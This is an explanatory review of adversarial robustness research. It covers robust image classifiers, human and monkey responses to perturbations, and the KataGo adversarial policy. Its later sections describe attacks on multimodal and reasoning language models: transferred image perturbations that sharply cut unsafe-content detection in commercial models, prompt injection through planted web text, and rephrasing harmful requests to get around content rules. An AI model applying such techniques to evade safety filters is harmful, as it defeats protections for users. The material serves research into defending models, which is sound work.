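| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 12.01 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 17.88 points |
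| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 29.47 points |

The column for matched architectures gives the better estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers also have better designs. However, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture of 94 models and used the accuracy of a related architecture instead. With exact matches only, the mean loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.47 to 13.96 points, though only ten models remain. On the L-infinity leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the mean loss rises slightly, to 7.92 points.

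The comparison may still understate the loss of accuracy, because many defended models trained on extra photographs or millions of synthetic images, while the matched ordinary networks mostly had only the standard training set. Two defended models were more accurate than their matched networks, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. The first was matched to a network with a related architecture. The second, an ImageNet model, was matched to one with the same architecture, but Bunzel deliberately used ImageNet networks trained with an older recipe, although better-trained versions exist.

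The average also includes models from as early as 2018. The ten most robust models on the L-infinity leaderboard for CIFAR-10 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models are 21.21 points below the best ordinary classifier. This larger gap may come from a lack of data, since CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-10. It may also arise because the classes in CIFAR-100 are harder to tell apart, if accuracy on such pictures depends on fine, fragile patterns.

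Some of the smallest losses in clean accuracy occur in classifiers that combine an ordinary network with a robust one. On RobustBench, a mixture by Bai and colleagues has 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The most robust entry has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, so the mixture is about ten points higher in clean accuracy and four points lower in robust accuracy. Another mixture by Bai and colleagues has the smallest loss that Bunzel found on the L-infinity leaderboard for CIFAR-10, 4.27 points relative to the best ordinary classifier.

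In a simple version of mixing, the combined classifier takes 75% of its probabilities from the robust network and 25% from the ordinary one. In the worst case, an attack makes the ordinary network give a wrong class a probability of 1. The combined answer is still right if the robust network gives the right class a lead of more than one third (0.25/0.75) over that class. On an unaltered picture, the ordinary network usually gives the right class a probability near 1, which corrects the robust network's mistake if its lead for a wrong class is less than about one third. Mixing can therefore help if the robust network has high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues use more elaborate rules for combining the two networks.

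This also shows that Tsipras and colleagues' task is a special case. Its strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the value doesn't indicate when the feature is wrong, and a classifier has to rely on either it or the weak features whenever they conflict. In photographs, robust evidence varies in strength, so a classifier can use fragile patterns mainly where the robust ones are indecisive. The mixture's four-point loss of robust accuracy suggests that doing so reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

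### Law, shortage or definition

The trade-off does not hold for every task. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable when a classifier can gain the last few points of accuracy on unperturbed inputs only from features that an attacker can reverse. Nobody has shown that photographs meet this condition at the usual perturbation budgets, but the separation between classes in the data sets does not rule it out. People can still recognise perturbed photographs, which makes a strict conflict between robustness and accuracy doubtful for the large majority of photographs, though not for the few that only a network classifies correctly.

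Most of the present loss of accuracy seems to come from a shortage of data. Networks learn robust rules that fit their training pictures but fail on new ones. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, clean and robust accuracy have risen together as networks trained on more pictures, although larger networks account for part of both gains. Lack of capacity is a less likely cause of the remaining loss, at least on CIFAR-10, where even Yang and colleagues' network could fit nearly all of its perturbed training pictures. A larger network may still be necessary to use more data. The definition of robustness probably accounts for a few points of the missing robust accuracy, but its effect on clean accuracy is unproven.

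VanillaBench cannot separate these causes, because its ordinary and robust networks trained on different data. A better test would train two networks of the same design on the same pictures, one ordinarily and one adversarially, and repeat this with larger and larger sets of pictures. The adversarial changes would need to be small enough that people never change their answer. If the difference in clean accuracy kept shrinking towards zero, lack of data would explain it. If it levelled off above zero, and larger networks didn't reduce it further, photographs would probably contain useful patterns that no robust classifier can use.

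## How human vision compares

Researchers usually choose perturbation budgets on the assumption that people will still classify the perturbed images correctly. The argument that robust classifiers must be possible because people are robust depends on the same assumption. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested it on people and on a monkey, and found that it holds for only some attacks and perturbation sizes.

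### Why the comparison is uneven

Nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain, so white-box attacks on people are impossible. Experimenters instead make perturbations designed to fool one or more networks and show people the altered pictures. These are transfer attacks, which can make even a fragile classifier look robust. Nakkiran's perturbations, for example, hardly ever fooled a new network of the same design. An attack that fails on people therefore gives only an upper bound on their robust accuracy, and probably a looser one than AutoAttack gives for a network.

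People also receive pictures differently from neural networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that a network receives the whole picture at full resolution, while the eye sees sharply only in the central five degrees or so of view. Fine changes elsewhere never reach the brain. The eyes also keep moving, so the brain gets many views of the same scene. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, whereas signals in the networks used in the study travel only forward. Showing a picture very briefly reduces these differences, because it leaves no time for a second look and little for feedback.

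If an adversarial example is defined as a picture that a person would still label correctly, no picture can be an adversarial example for people. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people with unlimited time decide the correct label and then testing people who had almost no time to look.

The experiments measure perturbations in different norms. Below, a "step" is 1/255 of the brightness range. L2 budgets are also converted to steps per colour value, assuming the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image. The usual ImageNet budget is four steps, which corresponds to an L2 length of 6.1.

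### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people on pairs of classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of a random high-contrast pattern that cut short visual processing. The participant then pressed one of two buttons.

To make perturbations that might transfer to people, the researchers attacked ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurred the image as the retina does. They allowed changes of up to 32 steps, which is eight times the usual ImageNet limit and plainly visible on screen. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same image, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer lined up with the image. The upright perturbations fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the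 inverted ones changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' answers.

People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations, but the effect was much smaller than in networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which errors rose 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. The experiment probably uses the same data, because each group has the same number of participants and the team includes several of the same researchers. Counting each participant once for every pair of classes they saw, only 61 of 91 did worse with upright perturbations than with inverted ones.

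A perturbation could cause errors just by hiding a cat's face, without making the cat look like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which both available answers were wrong. They might show an aeroplane, altered by 40 steps towards "dog", and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. Participants chose the perturbation's target class significantly more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. The bias was clear in quick answers but indistinguishable from noise in slow ones.

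The perturbations seem to carry some information about the wrong class that people can use. It is less certain that brief exposure made people vulnerable. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with inverted ones. The researchers accept that the perturbations may have covered important parts of the animals. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) finds the result less surprising because the changes were visible, and he asks for controls with other distortions, such as blur.

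### A bias is not a misclassification

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and no time limit. They showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a certain class. Three versions of the experiment, with 389, 396 and 389 participants recruited online, differed in what was compared:

- In the first, one picture of a cat was altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. People might have chosen the first just because the change had sharpened it.
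- In the second, one picture was altered towards a wrong class, and the other carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right. People might have chosen whichever looked more distorted.
- In the third, the researchers altered a picture of, say, an omelette towards "cat" in one version and towards "truck" in the other. Some trials asked which looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck.

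The third version is the most convincing because someone who just preferred the sharper or more distorted picture would choose it for both questions, but people's answers changed with the question. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they chose the picture that the networks favoured about 56% of the time, and this bias grew as the perturbation got larger.

Even two steps had a detectable effect. In the third version, people agreed with the perturbation on 52% of trials at that size, and a network that the attack was not made for agreed on 85.3%. Guessing would give 50%. If the perturbation decided some answers and guessing decided the rest, the perturbation would have decided 4% of the people's answers and 71% of the network's.

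Neither answer in this experiment was a mistake, because participants had to pick one and an omelette is neither a cat nor a truck. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial examples fool people, although it is sometimes reported as evidence that they do. People made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures. A person who calls the omelette an omelette but finds one version very slightly more cat-like has lost no robust accuracy. A network under attack gives the wrong label even when the right one is available, often with high confidence. Elsayed and colleagues had found some signs of lower confidence in people, who tended to answer more slowly when a perturbation pushed the picture away from its true class.

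The bias shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which such patterns do predict the label, better than one in which perturbations exploit only the quirks of a single network. The bias doesn't depend on the network's design closely matching that of human vision. Perturbations from a convolutional network biased people's choices to 51.5%, and those from a network based on self-attention, which compares all parts of a picture with each other, biased them to 52.5%. When people had to choose directly between the two kinds of perturbation, they strongly preferred those from the self-attention network. These followed the edges in the picture more closely, which suggests that part of the shared sensitivity is to shape.

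### Guessing what the machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out which wrong label a network gave an image. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments and left each image on the screen until the participant answered. Five of the experiments used "fooling images", which are patterns or coloured static that resemble nothing in particular but a network confidently labels as, for example, a bagel or a robin. These images have no correct label, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. Other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading texture.

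Zhou and Firestone reported that most participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often they agreed:

| Pictures | Number of choices | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
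| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Patterns, all labels | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last column can be high even when people rarely agree with the machine. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, people who matched the machine's label at least twice counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. Of the 335 people who chose among all 48 labels, including a group simply asked what each picture was, none agreed with the machine on half or more of the pictures.

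A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement between people and the network. One labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chainlink fence. For many others, people seem to have used a colour or a curve to rule out some of the labels. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 new participants ten of the patterns, with four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the researchers chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance is 25%. For example, the wrong labels for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano included "table lamp" and "missile".

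The researchers picked these competing labels by hand to be tempting, which partly explains the low figure. But the network chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, including the tempting ones, and still gave its answer with over 99% confidence. In another experiment, the researchers generated their own static-like pictures for two networks, and people agreed with the networks no more often than chance. Agreement was no better for pictures on which at least nine of ten networks agreed, and when the alternatives were tempting, people matched the networks' label less often than chance.

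Zhou and Firestone had suggested a distinction that explains most of both sets of results. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. People can report either impression, but a classifier can only pick the best label it has. Participants who had to choose from a list were similarly limited, so they could choose the same label as a network because a pattern resembled that object, without mistaking the pattern for the object.

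None of this shows how people interpret a faint change spread over a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even when forced to choose. They thought this might be because of the limits of the eye rather than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues answered that eyesight can't be the main difference, because networks also fail on changes that everyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

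### Fragile neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Recording from neurons avoids relying on what people choose to report. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, ran adversarial attacks on a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They recorded at 21 sites, each an electrode picking up the firing of nearby neurons, while the monkey looked at pictures for 100 milliseconds each.

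The researchers could not directly compute the gradient of the monkey's neural responses, so they fitted a network to the recorded responses and used it to compute perturbations that should change each site's response as much as possible. They then showed the monkey the perturbed images and refitted the network to the new recordings. The attack kept improving over six days. At an L2 budget of 1, its effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

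The researchers divided each site's change in response by its normal variation from picture to picture, and did the same for units in the last layer before the class scores of three networks. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The attack on the monkey used gradients from an imperfect substitute for its neurons, while the attacks on the networks used the networks' real gradients, so a better attack could only make the monkey's neurons look more fragile.

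A perturbation with an L2 length of 1 is smaller than a change from black to white in a single pixel (1.73), and averages about two-thirds of a step across the image. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, and the participants detected changes of this size with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A perturbation of length 4 or so made a site respond, on average, as strongly to the kind of picture that normally excited it least as to the kind that excited it most. At a length of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for the pictures that normally excited them most.

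Guo and colleagues suggest two possible answers to how an animal could recognise objects reliably with neurons like these. Either its behaviour is also fragile and nobody has attacked it well enough to show this, or the brain corrects the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons.

They don't know how such a correction would work, but simple averaging shows that it is possible. Suppose that 100 neurons all respond more to birds than to dogs, that an attacker can shift any one of them by 1 unit with a perturbation of length 1, and that the best perturbation for one neuron has no effect on the others. To shift all 100 with a perturbation of the same length, the attacker has to divide it among 100 perpendicular directions, which leaves a length of 0.1 for each. The average then moves by only 0.1 units. A real change from dog to bird moves all the neurons together, so the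 average responds to it in full and is therefore ten times as robust as any single neuron. Averaging would not help if the neurons shared their weak directions. The experiment attacked each site separately, so its results don't show whether they do.

Timing might matter too, because Guo and colleagues counted spikes only between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and feedback from other brain areas may correct some errors later. So even if the units in a robust network are as steady as a monkey's neurons, the network may be less robust than the monkey.

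### Perturbations made with robust networks

Guo and colleagues' first possibility, that behaviour is fragile too, led some of the same researchers to run an experiment on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) reasoned that attacks on people had mostly failed because experimenters had computed them on ordinary networks, which rely on patterns that people hardly use. An adversarially trained network ignores many of those patterns, so an attack on it has to change something that people might also notice.

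They tested 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern shown afterwards to interrupt visual processing, and the participant chose among nine animal categories. The largest image change allowed in the main comparisons had an L2 length of 30, or about 20 steps per value. People tolerate random noise of that size, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure.

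Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations were computed on a ResNet-50 trained adversarially at an L2 budget of 3, and were themselves given a budget of 30, people failed to name the original animal in about 90% of answers. When these perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category within the same budget had no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, which counts against the idea that people resist such attacks once they have time for feedback processing.

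These are misclassifications in a fuller sense than the earlier biases, because the right answer was among the nine choices and most people did not choose it. Gaziv and colleagues call the perturbations "wormholes" between categories. They also compared people with a second robust network of the same type, which the attack had not been made for. People needed about twice as much perturbation as that network did to make errors at the same rate, although the attack was probably better suited to the network.

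But 20 steps is a lot, and these pictures may really show another animal. Guo and colleagues had noted this problem a year earlier. Citing other work by Tramèr and colleagues, they wrote that L2 budgets above about 20 no longer preserve a picture's meaning, because an attacker can simply paste in a small object. With a budget of 30, an attacker can shift every colour value in a 69-by-69-pixel square by a quarter of the full range, and that square covers nearly a tenth of the picture, which is enough room to draw a small bird. If someone with plenty of time to look would also say "bird", the answer is not a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues ran into the same problem in their human test on much smaller pictures.

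The result for smaller perturbations is therefore more important, but less clear. Gaziv and colleagues report that targeted perturbations from their best network first affected one answer in ten at a budget of about 9, or six steps per value. The same ranking lists 196 for another network, far beyond any budget they tested, so the 9 is also best treated as approximate. If it is roughly right, people start to be affected not far above the usual ImageNet budget.

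### Optical illusions

Borji thinks it is misleading to compare adversarial examples to optical illusions, a common reply to worries about adversarial examples. He points out that designing an illusion takes skill, while a single gradient step can turn almost any photograph into an adversarial example. He also argues that illusions are a minor drawback of a visual system that measures contrast and relative differences, which makes it reliable almost everywhere else. He adds that different illusions affect different functions, such as motion or grouping, rather than object recognition alone.

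The difference in effort arises partly because artists who design illusions have no gradient to follow. Gaziv and colleagues had a rough substitute, and their computer altered 100 pictures in under five minutes. If illusions were rare only because they are hard to find, better substitutes should produce many more of them.

The other differences between illusions and attacks on classifiers are better supported. In a typical illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length, or two identical greys seem to differ in brightness. The viewer misjudges a quantity but still knows that the picture shows lines or grey squares. The designer also usually draws the figure from scratch, whereas an attack slightly alters an ordinary picture that the classifier labels correctly, so that it assigns the wrong category. Illusions show that human vision makes systematic errors, but they are very weak evidence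 about whether people's category judgements can survive small perturbations. The experiments with altered photographs are better evidence about that.

### Do more brain-like networks resist attacks better?

If human vision is more robust than networks, making networks more like it might make them robust. When Guo and colleagues looked for the network that best predicted the monkey's responses, three separate criteria all led them to one that had been adversarially trained. This is some evidence for the idea, but it shows only that training for robustness can bring a network closer to the brain. Making a network more like the brain might still not make it robust.

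In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop paper from October 2025, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested the reverse on 144 ImageNet networks. They took 105 scores from Brain-Score, a library of benchmarks that compare a network with recordings from visual cortex or with people's answers, or test it on set tasks such as recognising sketches. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at budgets of a quarter, a half and one step, far below the usual four, because most of the networks would have scored close to zero at four.

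A network's average similarity to neural recordings explained 9.4% of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget and 2.9% at the largest. Similarity to people's behaviour explained 5.7% and practically none, respectively. How brain-like a network is overall therefore barely predicts how well it will withstand attack.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Networks that classified by shape when shape and texture conflicted tended to be more robust, and so did networks whose responses to natural textures resembled those of an early visual area. Hoak and colleagues conclude that training networks to match people in these respects could make them more robust, but their data can't establish this. The 105 benchmarks and three budgets give 315 correlations, some of which would look strong by chance. The sample also includes adversarially trained networks.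 If adversarial training makes a network both more robust and more dependent on shape, the two will be correlated even if relying on shape does nothing for robustness.

Borrowing a mechanism from the brain is a more direct test. Biological neurons respond a little differently to the same input each time. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding such variation to networks makes them more robust, for sounds as well as pictures, but somewhat worse on unaltered inputs. The random variation makes the network's internal responses to clean and perturbed inputs overlap, so the effect of an attack is less distinct. However, randomness is also a well-known cause of gradient masking. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks with a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex because the networks' gradients did not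 work properly with AutoAttack. The researchers suspect that earlier reports overestimated the robustness of this design.

### How far people are robust

People are far more robust than ordinary networks to perturbations computed on those networks, despite a slight bias at two steps. They rarely name the wrong object at 16 steps when they have time to look, while four steps are enough to defeat an ordinary ImageNet classifier. When the perturbations are computed on robust networks, many of people's answers change at an average of 20 steps, and some possibly begin to change at around six. Human vision therefore gives no reason to expect perfect robust accuracy at large perturbation budgets, where the correct label itself becomes doubtful.

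It is much harder to say how people would do against an attack designed for them. At two steps, a perturbation made for some networks determined most of another network's choices and almost none of people's, so people lack most of the weaknesses that networks share. They may have other weaknesses that attacks made for networks would not reveal. The monkey's neurons had such weaknesses to perturbations too small for people to see, and finding them took several days of fitting and refitting.

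Guo and colleagues propose doing the same with behaviour. An experimenter would fit a network to one person's answers, attack that network, show the person the resulting pictures, and refit the network to the new answers, repeating the cycle many times. If the person still named four-step pictures correctly after the attack had stopped improving, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that people are robust at the usual budget.

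## Whether more capable systems are more robust

A network that sorts small pictures into ten classes has learned very little about the world, which might be why it is fragile. If so, systems should become more robust as they learn more. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the safety community had often assumed robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable and general.

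More capable systems could plausibly be more robust, since a system that understood pictures as well as a person does should rely on the same evidence and fail no more often. FAR.AI notes that pretraining on a large, general dataset makes image classifiers more robust. It also notes that KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human, still has trouble with positions that require careful counting. Today's systems may therefore be fragile because they are incompetent in ways that don't show up in their average scores.

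FAR.AI was less hopeful than the people it described. It gave a 20% chance that someone will solve the problem before "transformative AI" (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly), a 45% chance that someone will solve it later, and a 35% chance that nobody ever will. These are subjective guesses, and "solved" here means only that nobody can exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which is much easier to achieve than high robust accuracy.

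### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Greater capability has clearly brought one kind of robustness, which is robustness to natural variation in images. According to FAR.AI, the best accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures rose from 62% in 2012 to 91.0% about ten years later. Networks trained on larger and more varied collections also classify sketches, and pictures taken from odd angles or in poor light, more accurately. Tests of natural variation, like those of common corruptions, measure average performance.

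A network's average accuracy can improve without any change in its worst-case accuracy. Suppose a network mislabels one in a million of the altered versions of each picture that an attacker is allowed to use. Its accuracy on randomly chosen versions is 99.9999%, but its robust accuracy is zero because every picture has a version that it mislabels. A network that mislabels one in a billion makes a thousandth as many errors on random versions, but its robust accuracy is still zero. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 17³⁰⁷² versions within the usual limit on pixel changes, so many mislabelled versions remain, and gradients help an attacker find them. To resist attack, a more capable network would have to eliminate practically all its errors near each picture or make them too hard to find.

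### Attacks on models with broad training

CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, can recognize far more kinds of object than an ImageNet classifier, but its perceptual manifolds have almost as many dimensions as image space. FAR.AI illustrates CLIP's weakness with a typographic attack, in which a misleading word written in the image changes CLIP's answer. A person would read the word and still name the object correctly. The added word is plainly visible, so the attack falls outside the usual perturbation budgets.

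Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text and answer in words, are broader still. Attackers who have the weights nearly always succeed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists a 98% success rate for a white-box attack by Fu et al. It also lists more than 99.5% for attacks by Bagdasaryan et al. on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which match several kinds of input much as CLIP matches pictures and text. That entry, however, covers attackers with different degrees of access.

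Companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders compute perturbations on other networks and hope they transfer. As with people, a failed transfer attack is little evidence of how the model would fare against an attack designed for it. In 2023, a transferred attack by Dong et al. fooled Google's Bard 22% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time, according to the same survey.

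Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested 24 multimodal models, including several from 2026. They altered a photograph until three CLIP networks matched it to a different target scene, and then asked each model to describe both the altered photograph and the target scene. A language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as a success if the rating exceeded 0.5. The table compares their attack with two attacks from 2025, AnyAttack and M-Attack.

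| Model | AnyAttack, 16/255 | M-Attack, 16/255 | Nie and colleagues, 16/255 | Nie and colleagues, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 29.1% | 77.2% | 52% |
| Claude 4.6 | 1.4% | 42.8% | 81.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 1.7% | 38.2% | 80.9% | 53% |

GPT-5.4 would have seemed almost immune if it had been tested only with AnyAttack. Attack success rose from 45% on GPT-4V to 77.2% on GPT-5.4, but attacks improved in that time and the two studies measured success differently, so the rise doesn't show that newer models are more fragile.

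The budget of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet. At that size, the perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used rarely make people name the wrong object when they have time to look. Nie and colleagues' perturbations contain clearer outlines of the target scene, so they might affect people more, which would be worth testing. Even at 8/255, the attack succeeded 47.7% of the time on average across six commercial models.

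The errors also affect practical tasks. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained unsafe content such as violence. The attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe pictures from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports attacks that succeeded up to 93% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the target model during preparation. With a limited number of queries, the rate reached 97%. Both figures are best results, not averages. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of less than about eight steps per pixel value.

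It is harder to tell whether more capable models resist attacks better. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on ten leading commercial models, slightly less than the 81.7% on fourteen other widely used models. The highest rate, 95.5%, was on LLaVA 1.6, an older open model that uses a CLIP network to process images. An attack computed on CLIP suits such a model, so the high rate may have little to do with the model's lower capability.

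Perturbations computed on much simpler networks can also fool more capable models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports attacks computed on three ordinary image classifiers and tested on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the models classified 79.18% of the clean pictures correctly, and 56.80% under the strongest earlier attack. The paper's own method lowered the average by over 9% more. Despite their broad training, these models therefore still share weaknesses with ordinary classifiers, although the earlier attack left most of their correct answers unchanged.

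The best evidence of improvement between generations comes from *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which tested several attacks that alter both a picture and its caption. Each model had to judge whether the two matched. SGA, an earlier attack included for comparison with the paper's own, succeeded 69.01% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 68.57% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 32.92% on GPT-5 Nano and 47.44% on GPT-5 Mini. The newer models did much better, but size didn't help, since the attack fooled GPT-5 Mini more often than the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The test may also overstate some models' robustness, because a model that says "yes" too readily would look robust.

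None of these transfer studies measures commercial models' robust accuracy as RobustBench defines it. That would require a white-box attack, which only the companies that own the models can run.

### More time to reason

Companies also make language models more capable by letting them reason longer before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning lowers the success rate of attacks on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train the models to resist these attacks.

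In one test, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore all the text between two tags. The attacker could write anything between the tags and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with examples of the wrong behaviour. For any fixed number of examples, its success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the goal was seven times the correct answer, the success rate rose before it fell, probably because a model with very little time to reason couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. In another test, the model answered questions with the help of a web page that contained planted instructions, and longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

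Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, with averages of 15.6 to 16.8.

Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could rephrase a harmful request as an innocent question about a similar subject, making it debatable whether a helpful answer broke any rule. Longer reasoning also offered limited protection against a white-box attacker who could directly set the model's internal representation of the attacking text. Such attacks soon succeeded nearly every time if the size of these representations was unlimited. More reasoning helped when their size was limited, but a strong enough attack still worked quite well.

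Attackers can interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and left it more vulnerable, though o1-preview mostly withstood it. Attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on typical ones, at all but the lowest reasoning level, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

The image task was a much weaker test. Zaremba and colleagues tested a multimodal version of o1 on two sets of difficult images: ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, and images that Dong et al. had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Bard. Accuracy on both sets generally rose with longer reasoning, but nobody had optimised either set against o1. Accuracy also rose on the unaltered versions of the Bard images, so the model may have become better at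 recognising difficult images without becoming less sensitive to perturbations.

Follow-up studies have narrowed the result. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also benefit from longer reasoning, but that it consistently made models less robust when attackers could access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training, and that differences in model size don't explain this.

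Nie and colleagues tested the effect on images with newer models, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning. Their attack's success rate did not consistently fall as reasoning increased. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time at a high level of reasoning.

Longer reasoning protects well against some attacks and hardly at all against others. One possible explanation, still a conjecture, is that planted text leaves the original information available to the model, while a perturbation changes the information it gets from a picture. In the mathematics test, the tags and the real question remain in the prompt, and the model can go back to them. If the information from a perturbed picture already indicates a market scene, reasoning for longer may just produce a more detailed description of a market.

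### A superhuman program that loses to bad play

Go ought to be an easier case for robustness than image classification. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs play far better than any human, while image classifiers only match or slightly exceed people on some tests. An attacker can make only legal moves, and a Go program trains entirely against an opponent that is trying to beat it.

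In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

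The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights or gradients. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

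Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the protected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring.

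Search made KataGo harder to beat, but not by enough. The adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

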